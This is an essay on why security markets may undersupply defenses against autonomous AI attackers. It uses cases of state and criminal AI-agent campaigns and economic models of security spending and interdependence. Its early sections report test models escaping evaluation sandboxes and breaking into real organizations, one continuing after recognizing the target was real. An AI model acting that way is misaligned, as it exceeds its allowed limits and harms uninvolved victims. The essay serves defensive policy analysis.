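# Why security markets may undersupply defenses against autonomous AI attackers

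## Autonomous AI attackers and what would stop them

An autonomous AI attacker is an AI agent that plans and carries out most steps of a computer break-in itself, whether or not a person told it to attack. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool performs it, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. Ordinary attack software stops when its script fails, but an agent can try something else. One operator can also run many agents against many targets at once.

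Criminals or governments direct most of the autonomous AI attackers on record. A few have broken into real systems without anyone telling them to, and so far these break-ins have been side effects of AI companies' own tests.

Governments now treat these attackers as a present problem. On December 1, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no count (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). A few days earlier, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The FBI warned on December 5 about campaigns that have run since at least October, with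 people still directing them (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

CISA's officials also noted that the new tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of organizations attacked, but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same observation and listed the weaknesses: passwords left in code, missing logins, and badly configured systems. So defenses against much of this already exist. Whether organizations will buy them, and whether anyone will pay for defenses that protect everybody at once, is largely an economic question.

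### Three campaigns that people directed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have published detailed accounts of three campaigns. Both companies sell products that worried customers might buy, so they may have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. However, the details they report often make the cases look less alarming.

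In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, confirms a handful of successful intrusions, and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred that figure from the tempo and volume of requests, so it measures the AI's share of the labor and is weak evidence of who made the important decisions.

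People picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step. At the peak, the model sent thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. A year ago, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

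The campaign that Unit 42 reported on July 30, 2026 came closer to full autonomy but achieved less. An operator in Zhuhai, China, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek inside an open-source agent program and gave it orders by chat message. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent looked for servers running a program with a known flaw, found 84, and gave up when its attempts failed. It then compared ten families of products by how many copies were exposed to the internet and chose a popular workflow program with about 647,000. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 copies in China, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent never found one. Unit 42 estimated that the agent did in minutes targeting work that would take hundreds of hours by hand.

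Accounts differ on how much the operator did in that session. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's security center (RSOC), describes a person who sent one instruction and walked away. Unit 42's researchers were more careful, reporting that they could not recover any input after the initial task, so there may have been some.

The same operator also attacked by hand, taking data from three organizations and gaining control of 11 installations of another program. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across both methods, and every confirmed success came from the manual attacks. The agent exposed the operation by opening the operator's own files to the internet, which let Unit 42's researchers read the instructions to the models, as one of their directors told the trade publication IT Brew. Unit 42 concluded that the agent had narrowly failed, because targets with weaker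 settings would have let it in. That seems right, though ordinary settings did stop an attacker working at machine speed.

The third case, described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026), was a ransomware attack in which the attacker used AI agents to break into a company's network. The agents mapped the network, collected passwords from the company's code, seized its master administrator credentials and put its own AI services to work for the attacker. This took under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that human teams would need around two weeks, which would make the agents about eight times as fast if that means working hours and more than thirty times as fast if it means calendar time. The attacker used more than 50 catalogued techniques and needed no previously unknown flaw. One control that held was a rule blocking unapproved changes to the company's infrastructure code,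 which kept the agents from planting backdoors there.

Unit 42 gave no percentage for the AI's share of this intrusion. The attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Some of what Unit 42 knows about the AI models involved comes from what the attacker said during negotiations. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who called it "a human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work."

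In these cases, humans contributed only a few decisions and a few minutes of work, but those decisions still seem to matter for success. This may be changing quickly. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's threat researchers had found a system that succeeded on its own, though it favored speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces.

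### Attackers that nobody sent

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which a Claude model reached the open internet and got into a real organization's systems. Meta has reported a case of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

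Anthropic's testers had asked the models to break into fictional companies and had told them, wrongly, that they had no internet access. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One carried on after recognizing that its target was real, and another stopped. They needed only simple methods, exploiting weak passwords and missing logins. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

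Victims have to do the same defensive work whether a criminal sent the AI agent or nobody did, but the two cases differ in who can be held responsible. A ransomware gang may be beyond the reach of any court, while an AI company can be found and has money to pay damages.

### Four kinds of defense, and who could pay for them

Defenses against these attackers fall into four kinds of goods, which differ in whom a seller can charge. The campaign that Unit 42 reported in July encountered all four kinds.

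The most familiar defenses protect a single organization. They include monitoring software, firewalls, consultants who respond to break-ins, and the staff time needed to set systems up properly. The login requirement that defeated the agent is another example. Sellers can charge the organizations they protect and refuse to serve those that do not pay, so an ordinary market can work. The term "the security market" mostly refers to this kind of trade.

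Fixes to software that many organizations use are harder to sell. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. The makers of the workflow program had already published patches for both vulnerabilities that the agent tried to use, so those attacks could work only on servers whose owners had not installed the patches. A company that sells software can recover the cost of patches through its price, but volunteers who maintain free software charge nothing for it, and anyone may copy their fixes. Besides any price they pay, users must also spend time installing each patch and deal with the disruption.

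Threat intelligence is information about attackers' methods and targets that helps others detect them. Unit 42 published its findings and shared them with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use shared intelligence to protect their own customers. A provider can charge subscribers, and an alliance can ask its members to contribute, but a warning costs almost nothing to pass on, and those who receive it second-hand pay nothing. CISA provides its warnings for free, funded by taxpayers.

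AI developers' safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, using software to detect misuse, and banning accounts. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that violated its policies, and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign and has since analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A developer can charge its customers for these safeguards, but the organizations that benefit most are outsiders who will never learn that a refused request would have led to an attack on them. A developer's safeguards also cover only its own models. The operator in the July campaign chose DeepSeek, which had minimal safety controls, and Unit 42 thought the controls on Western models had probably led to that choice.

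### The economics of security

Markets undersupply a defense when nobody provides it even though its total value to everyone affected exceeds its cost. Suppose ten households share a lane with a broken lamp. The repair costs $200 and would be worth $50 to each household, or $500 in total, but no household gains enough to pay for it alone, so the lane stays dark. A successful break-in does not prove undersupply, because preventing some break-ins costs more than the losses they cause.

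Several things can produce that result. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as smoke from a neighbor's garden fire. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily charge for, such as a town's fireworks, which people can watch without contributing. A patch to free software is close to a pure public good. Information asymmetry means that one side of a sale knows more about quality than the other, as when the owner of a used car knows more about its gearbox than the buyer does. Liability is the legal duty to bear a loss, and it gives a shop that must pay when a customer slips on its wet floor a reason to mop.

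Economists had these ideas long before Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, who is usually credited with first applying them systematically to computers. His *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that insecurity "is at least as much due to perverse incentives," contrary to the view that better technology would solve the problem. Its opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could almost never meet it. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

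Anderson took another example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine, yet would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson also used a model of the used-car market to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. He did not try to measure how much insecurity comes from incentives and how much from technology, so his claim that incentives matter "at least as much" is a judgment based on examples. Later researchers did collect data.

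Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that the idea for the field grew out of a dinner with Varian in May 2000, and that the conference talk in December 2001 drew only about 17 listeners. The two organized the first workshop on the subject in Berkeley in June 2002, and scattered observations began to develop into a discipline.

One argument in the 2001 paper applies directly to attackers that never tire. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1 percent. To reliably stop an attacker who needs only one bug, the defender would have to find nearly all of them. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which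 does not follow from his own inputs; the corrected figures strengthen his argument.)

AI agents make testing hours cheap for both attackers and defenders. In Anderson's setup, the defender would need a billion testing hours a year, a hundred times more than it has, to find even 63 percent of the bugs within the year. No human team could supply that many hours, but AI agents conceivably could if somebody paid for them. However, both of Unit 42's cases depended on weaknesses that people already knew how to fix.

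## How much defense a firm buys when attacks get cheaper

Many organizations leave weaknesses open that they know how to fix, and for a long time this did most of them little harm, partly because a criminal who wants money has reason to attack only when the chance of success times the take exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a break-in would bring in $10,000 and half of all attempts succeed, so that each attempt earns $5,000 on average. A criminal who must spend $8,000 on skilled labor for each attempt would lose money on average, and so has reason to leave the firm alone even though half of the attempts would succeed.

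### Why attackers left most weak targets alone

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) used this calculation to explain why most internet users come through each year unharmed, even though most have plenty of weak points and security engineers usually assume that an attacker will find the weakest point of any system. They argued that internet criminals attack in bulk, so an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it reaches. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get someone into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

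The effect of cheaper attacks on defense spending depends a lot on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of victims. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, called an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost. Spam and self-spreading viruses are scalable, and since they reach nearly everyone, everyone needs a defense against them. Attacks that take work on each target are not scalable. Roitzsch (2010), summarizing Herley's argument in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, reported that $2,800 pays for a mass attack on 350 million users but reaches only 386 people if the attacker spends an hour at the minimum wage on each. Herley's own paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concluded that targeting people individually is profitable only if they are worth far more than average and the attacker can tell who they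 are.

Telling profitable targets from unprofitable ones is also expensive. If one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, Herley noted that a mammogram, after decades of refinement, comes back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it. An attacker who gets in still has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal passwords need accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

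This account concerns ordinary internet users more than companies, but attackers seem to economize in the same way when they choose which vulnerabilities to use. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that, because building an exploit (a working method of breaking in through a vulnerability) has a large fixed cost, mass attackers would mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer the easy ones and take up new ones slowly. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

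### What AI changes for the attacker

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI is ending the protection that "trailing-edge" organizations have had from being too obscure and unprofitable to attack. These organizations have old systems, few security staff and slow patching. In Murphy and Stone's account, attackers needed a person at most steps, skilled attackers were far fewer than weak targets, and the police caught some of the most damaging attackers. An AI agent can run many of the steps itself and coach a novice through the others. Murphy and Stone also expect agents to hide habits that help investigators identify attackers, such as reusing tools and keeping regular working hours. That last prediction looks doubtful so far, because the agent in the July 2026 campaign exposed its operator's files to the internet.

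In the example above, an attempt that costs $8,000 has to succeed 80 percent of the time to break even. If an agent cuts the cost to $500, a 5 percent success rate is enough. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that agents do not need to be expert hackers, because an attacker who can afford to fail repeatedly needs only a few successes. They expect agents to go after small, custom-built and poorly maintained systems. Attackers used to ignore these because the cost of an exploit for a rare system is spread over few victims. Choosing targets is also getting cheaper, as it did in the July campaign.

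Cheaper attempts do not guarantee a bigger take. Roitzsch pointed out that mass production lowers the price of what attackers steal: if there are more stolen bank passwords but no more accomplices to move the money, each password is worth less. Suppose a glut cut the take in the example from $10,000 to $1,000. An attempt would then earn $500 on average, so even one that cost only $500 would no longer make a profit. Zhuo and colleagues expect the take to rise instead, because an agent can read a victim's files, find the most valuable ones and tailor the attack to them. Much of Roitzsch's objection also does not apply to ransomware, since the victim pays the attacker directly and nothing has to be resold.

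Murphy and Stone add that firms will have less time to react. One of them used an AI model, published descriptions of serious vulnerabilities, and the code's change history to build working exploits within hours. Attackers who can do the same will often have an exploit ready before a slow organization has installed the patch.

### What firms do now

Murphy and Stone cited the British government's 2025 survey of businesses to show that trailing-edge organizations are common. Only 32 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor login (which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 percent had trained any staff in security during the previous year. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers 2,112 businesses questioned between August and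 December 2025, the figures for the same three practices were 34, 47 and 19 percent.

Size explains much of the difference between firms. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 90 percent require two-factor login and 84 percent train staff. Among those with fewer than ten employees, 43 percent require two-factor login, up from 35 percent a year earlier, and 14 percent train staff. Businesses with 10 to 49 employees did worse on some measures, with the share that had assessed their security risks falling from 48 to 41 percent.

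It is less clear that these firms are making a mistake. DSIT found that 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, mostly fraudulent emails. By their own estimates, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only the worst 5 percent cost £4,000 or more. The share reporting ransomware fell from 3 percent to 1 percent. DSIT warns that firms can report only what they notice, and that a survey of this size is bad at measuring rare and very expensive cases. Murphy and Stone write that firms have been broadly right to expect few attacks or little damage, but they add in a footnote that these expectations are probably wrong even today, because one breach can be devastating.

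### The Gordon-Loeb model

A firm that wants to know how much to spend has its own calculation to make. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the version that researchers and consultants still use. Let v be the chance that an attack on the firm succeeds with its current defenses, and let z be the extra money that the firm spends on security. After spending z, the chance that an attack succeeds is

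v/(az+1)^b

where a and b measure how much protection the money buys. If a is 0.0001 per dollar and b is 1, the first $10,000 cuts the chance of a break-in to half of what it was, and a second $10,000 cuts it only to a third. This builds in diminishing returns, and no amount of money brings the chance all the way to zero.

Let L be the yearly probability of an attack times the loss if it succeeds. A firm that spends nothing extra should expect to lose vL a year. A firm that spends z expects to lose less but has to pay z, so its total expected cost is

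vL/(az+1)^b + z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. An extra dollar saves vabL/(az+1)^(b+1). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best spending:

z* = [(vabL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1]/a.

If vabL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best extra spending is zero.

Gordon and Loeb proved that with this formula z* never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. When b is 1, the limit is 25 percent. They also proved the 37 percent limit for a second formula, in which the chance of a break-in after spending z is v^(az+1), so money does little for a system that is almost certain to be breached. With a at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, the best spending is zero if v is below about 0.1, because the system is already safe, and also if v is above about 0.7, because the system is too expensive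 to protect. A firm with very old systems might therefore sensibly give up on defending them. Cheaper attacks would narrow the range where that holds. If L were ten times larger because attacks had become ten times as likely, giving up would make sense only if v were above about 0.97.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented firm and invented numbers. Attacks on the firm succeed half the time (v = 0.5), a is 0.0001 per dollar, and b is 1. A break-in would cost the firm $2 million and earn the attacker $10,000. Such a large gap between the victim's loss and the attacker's gain is plausible. According to Murphy and Stone, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses and collected about $250,000.

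At $8,000 an attempt, the firm is not worth attacking. The firm still estimates a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, because some attackers misjudge their prospects or want something other than money. L is then $20,000 and vabL is exactly 1, so the best extra spending is zero. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, an attempt earns ten times its cost on average, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to 50 percent. L is then $1 million and vabL is 50. The square root of 50 is about 7.07, so the best extra spending is 6.07 divided by 0.0001, or about $60,700.

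| Yearly probability of an attack | Expected loss with no extra spending | Best extra spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 4% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $21,600 | $31,600 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $60,700 | $70,700 |

Spending the $60,700 cuts the firm's total expected cost from $500,000 a year to about $131,400. A firm that keeps spending nothing is therefore about $369,000 a year worse off on average. Its failure to spend is undersupply even if a break-in harms nobody else. A firm that responds perfectly is still much worse off than before attacks got cheaper, and it also suffers some break-ins.

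The size of a loss matters as much as its probability. If a break-in would cost this firm less than $20,000, its best choice would be to spend nothing extra on defense, even if an attack were certain. Nearly all the breaches in the British survey cost less than that. Most of those were fraudulent emails, and an AI agent inside a company's network could do far more damage. Still, cheaper attacks mostly change how much firms with a lot to lose should spend, and a small shop may be right to ignore them.

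### Why firms adjust late

The invented firm raises its defense spending from zero to $60,700 only if it knows that attacks have become more likely, and it probably won't know. With a 50 percent chance of an attack and a 50 percent chance that it succeeds, the firm suffers a break-in in one year out of four. About 42 percent of such firms would go three years without one, and their managers could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Failed attempts would warn firms, but many would miss them, since only 32 percent of British businesses use security monitoring tools. Even successful break-ins can go unnoticed, as they did at both of the organizations that Anthropic managed to contact after its models had entered their systems.

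Murphy and Stone report that companies tend to raise security spending dramatically after an attack but have no reason to raise it after a quiet year. DSIT's figures suggest a weaker reaction. After a breach or attack, 61 percent of businesses took some action to prevent another, most often by changing staff or training. The rest did nothing, which may be reasonable after a fraudulent email that cost nothing.

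Firms that see the danger can still be slow to act. An audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax, an American credit reporting company, installed patches, and a direct competitor had suffered a large breach. Two years after starting to modernize, Equifax had still not met several key goals. When the makers of a program it used announced a serious vulnerability in March 2017, its staff patched most copies within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole the records of about 148 million Americans, and the company agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation. Murphy and Stone add that if attacks surge across the whole economy, thousands of firms will try to hire the same scarce specialists at once, so firms that delayed their spending would get less protection for the same money.

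Even a firm that avoids these problems and tries to calculate its best spending needs values for a and b, which its spending records don't show. Loeb has explained in lecture slides that measuring the benefit precisely would require knowing what the losses would have been without the spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, recommends that a firm put a value on each set of information, estimate its chance of a breach, and then add money wherever the next $1 million saves more than $1 million. But the guide says there is no absolute procedure for finding out how much each million saves, and its worked example assumes the figures.

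Misjudging a can lead to a large error in spending. In the invented example, the best spending would be about $21,400 if a were ten times as high, because a small amount would remove most of the risk. It would be about $123,600 if a were a tenth as high, and zero if a were a fiftieth as high. A manager who does not know how well security products work therefore cannot tell whether to spend a lot or nothing, even if they know the danger exactly.

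### Where the model fails

Gordon and Loeb proved, for two formulas describing how spending reduces risk, that a firm's best spending on security never exceeds about 37 percent of its expected loss. They left open whether the limit held in general. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. For defenses that remove a threat completely once a firm has spent enough, he found cases where the best spending is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition about how smoothly the risk falls, he found cases close to 100 percent. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the limit to many other formulas, so it may hold widely, but it depends on how the defense works.

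Some writers still treat the 37 percent figure as a budget cap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the controls that companies put on their own AI agents, and warns that a program that spends more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring." A firm that followed this advice would be underprotected if it needed a defense of the kind Willemson described. The figure is also a bad spending target. At a 50 percent probability of attack, 37 percent of the invented firm's expected loss is $184,000, three times its optimal spending.

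The model also assumes that the firm cannot affect how often it is attacked, but Herley's account implies that it can. After the invented firm spends $60,700, about 7 percent of attacks succeed, which still earns the attacker about $707 for each $500 attempt. If the firm spent $90,000, 5 percent would succeed and an attempt would earn no profit. Provided that attackers could see this and all had the same costs, they would go elsewhere, and the firm's total cost would be $90,000 instead of $131,400. So Gordon and Loeb's answer can be too low. Deterrence is worthwhile only while attempts are fairly expensive. Below about $350 an attempt, it costs more than tolerating some break-ins, and at $100 it would cost $490,000. A small cut in the cost of attacks can therefore be a reason to build defenses strong enough to deter attackers, but after a very deep cut, deterrence costs more than it saves.

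Several other assumptions in the Gordon-Loeb model fit autonomous AI attackers poorly. Gordon and Loeb considered a single threat in a single period, with attack probability, loss and vulnerability all fixed. Later work has loosened this. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, models attacks that arrive in bunches. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, but a firm without any security staff may have to hire someone before it can use anything else it buys. At a 4 percent probability of attack, the invented firm gains only $10,000 a year when it spends the optimal amount, and a specialist's salary could use that up in the first month or two.

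Gordon and Loeb said their model was not meant for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets. That excludes some of the critical infrastructure that American and Swiss officials say AI-assisted attackers have already entered. Herley's analysis also leaves out attackers who don't want money, including governments and the AI models that broke into real companies during tests.

The loss L includes only the firm's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues that also counts losses to other organizations and individuals. Including those losses can raise the amount worth spending well above what the firm would choose for itself.

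## When one organization's weak security harms others

The hypothetical firm counts only its own $2 million loss from a break-in, but other people usually lose something too. An intruder can copy customers' records, use the firm's network connections to get into a supplier, stop its production so that buyers go without parts, or use its computers to attack strangers.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced the damage along supply chains and found that customers of the firms hit directly lost about four times as much profit as those firms did. Some of the customers' lost sales presumably went to rivals, so society as a whole lost less than that.

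Firms ignore the losses that their weak security causes others because they rarely have to pay for them. Someone who suffers fraud two years after a data theft can seldom tell which of several breaches was responsible. Equifax had to pay at least $380 million, but that minimum comes to about $2.60 for each American whose records the attackers took. Customers and suppliers can demand better security in their contracts with a firm, but other people harmed by a breach have no such contract.

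### What outsiders' losses add

Suppose that a break-in at the invented firm costs other people a further $4 million, and that the chance of an attack is still 50 percent a year. The extra spending that is best for the firm is still about $60,700. Applied to the full $6 million loss, the Gordon-Loeb formula gives about $112,500 as the best amount for the firm and outsiders combined. Spending that much would leave outsiders about $59,800 a year better off but the firm about $21,900 a year worse off, so a manager who answers only to the firm's owners has no reason to do it.

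Cheaper attacks are more likely, which widens the gap between the extra security spending that is best for the firm and the amount that is best for everyone. When the chance of an attack was 1 percent, the firm's best extra spending was zero, while the best amount for everyone was about $7,300. At 50 percent, the gap was about $51,800.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues made the same change to their model and showed that counting outsiders' losses raises the optimal security spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. In the example, that loss is $1 million a year before any extra spending, so the limit is $370,000, about seven times the actual increase. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how much firms underspend.

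To estimate the real shortfall, researchers would need to know how large external losses are and how much of them firms already bear. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to get rough magnitudes. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded only that these losses "may lead to rational underinvestment." The calculation above also assumes that only the firm can prevent outsiders' losses. If customers could protect themselves cheaply, for example by freezing their credit files, the firm's optimal security spending would be lower.

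### When a firm's protection depends on its partners

A partner's weak security can also make a firm less willing to spend on protecting itself. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) explained this using airline baggage screening. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, which is how Pan Am lost Flight 103 in 1988. Screening is therefore worth less to an airline whose partners don't screen.

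Their basic model has two identical firms that each decide whether to buy a defense. Let p be the yearly chance of a direct break-in at an unprotected firm, and q the chance that an intruder reaches a firm through an unprotected partner. The defense costs c and stops every direct break-in, but it doesn't stop intruders who come through the partner. A break-in costs L, and a second one in the same year does no further damage.

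Take p = 0.2, q = 0.25 and L = $1 million. (q can be larger than p because an intruder may pass through a partner without harming it.) If the defense costs $180,000, a firm's expected yearly cost is:

| | Partner buys the defense | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the defense | $180,000 | $430,000 |
| Firm does not | $200,000 | $400,000 |

If the partner buys, the firm saves $20,000 by buying too. If the partner does not buy, the firm loses $30,000 by buying, because a quarter of the time an intruder would get in through the partner anyway. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms buy and one where neither does. Each firm pays $220,000 a year more when neither buys.

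A firm will pay up to pL for the defense ($200,000 here) if its partner is protected, but only up to pL(1−q), or $150,000, if its partner is not. Both firms therefore buy the defense if it costs less than $150,000, and neither buys it if it costs more than $200,000. At prices in between, each buys only if the other does.

A defense that costs more than $200,000 can still leave two firms better off if both buy it. At $300,000, for example, each would pay $300,000 instead of $400,000. But each could save money by not buying, whatever the other did. Reassuring each firm about the other's plans would solve the problem if the defense cost $180,000, but at $300,000 somebody would have to change what the firms pay.

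The width of the middle range depends heavily on q. Kunreuther and Heal describe q as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag it has already accepted, but in their payoffs it is the whole chance of harm from the partner. If 0.25 were only the chance that a break-in at the partner spreads, the total risk from the partner would be 5 percent and the middle range would shrink to $190,000 to $200,000.

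More partners make the problem worse in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With ten unprotected partners, the most a firm would pay for the defense falls to $200,000 × 0.75^10, or about $11,300. Kunreuther and Heal proved that this amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected partners grows.

The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that repeated break-ins do not each do their full damage. If they did, the defense would always be worth $200,000 to the firm, whatever its partners did. Full damage from every break-in seems more realistic for repeated thefts than for an attack that destroys a company. The second assumption is that the defense does nothing against intruders who come through a partner. Airlines could not easily screen transferred bags, but a firm can limit what its suppliers' accounts may reach, so the model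 probably overstates how much partners' weak security discourages spending.

### Tipping

When firms wait for each other to buy protection, persuading one of them may be enough to get the others to buy. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three firms, one of which is much more likely than the others to pass harm on. With the loss scaled up to $1 million, protection costs each of the other two firms $85,000. While the third firm is unprotected, neither is willing to pay more than about $71,000. Once it buys protection, each is willing to pay at least $90,000, so both buy. Economists call this tipping. One firm's purchase can also persuade a second, and their two purchases can then persuade a third.

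Heal and Kunreuther proved that when a breach is equally likely to spread to any other firm, the smallest group whose investment in security can tip the rest into investing consists of the firms whose weak security does the most harm to others. A widely connected software or IT supplier would therefore be a better place to start than thousands of small customers. Tipping cannot work on firms for which the defense costs more than it would save them even if every other firm were protected.

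Private organizations can sometimes bring about this change. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require members to screen bags and refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not. Large companies could likewise refuse to connect their networks to suppliers that lack basic protections. Such a rule gives the supplier a reason to care about the harm it might do to that customer, though not about harm to strangers.

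### Underinvestment without waiting

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The paper is preliminary and gives only their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland or the Federal Reserve Board, where they work. In one of its models, financial institutions are linked in a network, and a break-in at one can spread along every path to others. Each institution chooses what share of its own direct risk to remove, at a cost that rises with the square of that share.

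Nagaraj and Lee prove that each institution sets its security spending according to the harm that can come back to it through the network. The level of spending that is best for the group also depends on the harm each institution passes to the others. Each institution therefore underspends in proportion to its reach, meaning how much of its risk spreads to others along all paths. The shortfall is zero only for an institution whose break-ins can't spread.

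Suppose two firms are linked and a quarter of each one's risk passes to the other. Each then buys 80 percent of the protection that would be best for both. A supplier that passes a quarter of its risk to each of ten customers, none of which can pass any risk back, buys only about 29 percent of the protection that would be best for the whole group.

In this model, expected losses add up, so a partner's weakness leaves a firm worse off but doesn't make the firm's own protection any less useful. A firm's best choice therefore doesn't depend on what the others do, and tipping is impossible. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only cutting the links between firms or requiring a minimum level of prevention would close the gap. That conclusion goes further than their theorem, which doesn't cover contracts or payments from the firms that benefit.

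Nagaraj and Lee also simulated 200 firms, each able to spread a break-in directly to about six others. Requiring every firm to spend the amount on security that was best for the whole network cut expected harm by 39 percent. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figure is not an estimate for real banks.

The theorem assumes that every institution faces the same rate of direct attacks, whatever defenses it buys. Nagaraj and Lee also model attackers who choose their targets, and show that a system shared by many firms becomes the most attractive target once enough firms depend on it. But they prove underinvestment only for attackers who don't respond to defenses.

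### When attackers go next door

The result can reverse if the attacker responds to the firm's defenses. If each attempt costs the attacker $500, the invented firm's best choice for itself is to spend the $90,000 that makes attacking it unprofitable. This also protects its customers from this attacker, so the firm has no reason to spend more on their behalf, even though it ignored their potential $4 million loss when setting its budget.

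Once an attempt costs the attacker less than about $350, the firm prefers to tolerate some break-ins rather than deter them all. Between roughly $200 and $350, deterrence would still be better for everyone together. At $300 an attempt, for example, it would cost about $156,700, while the best alternative would cost about $234,900 a year, including outsiders' losses. Cheaper AI agents could therefore bring back the undersupply that deterrence had removed.

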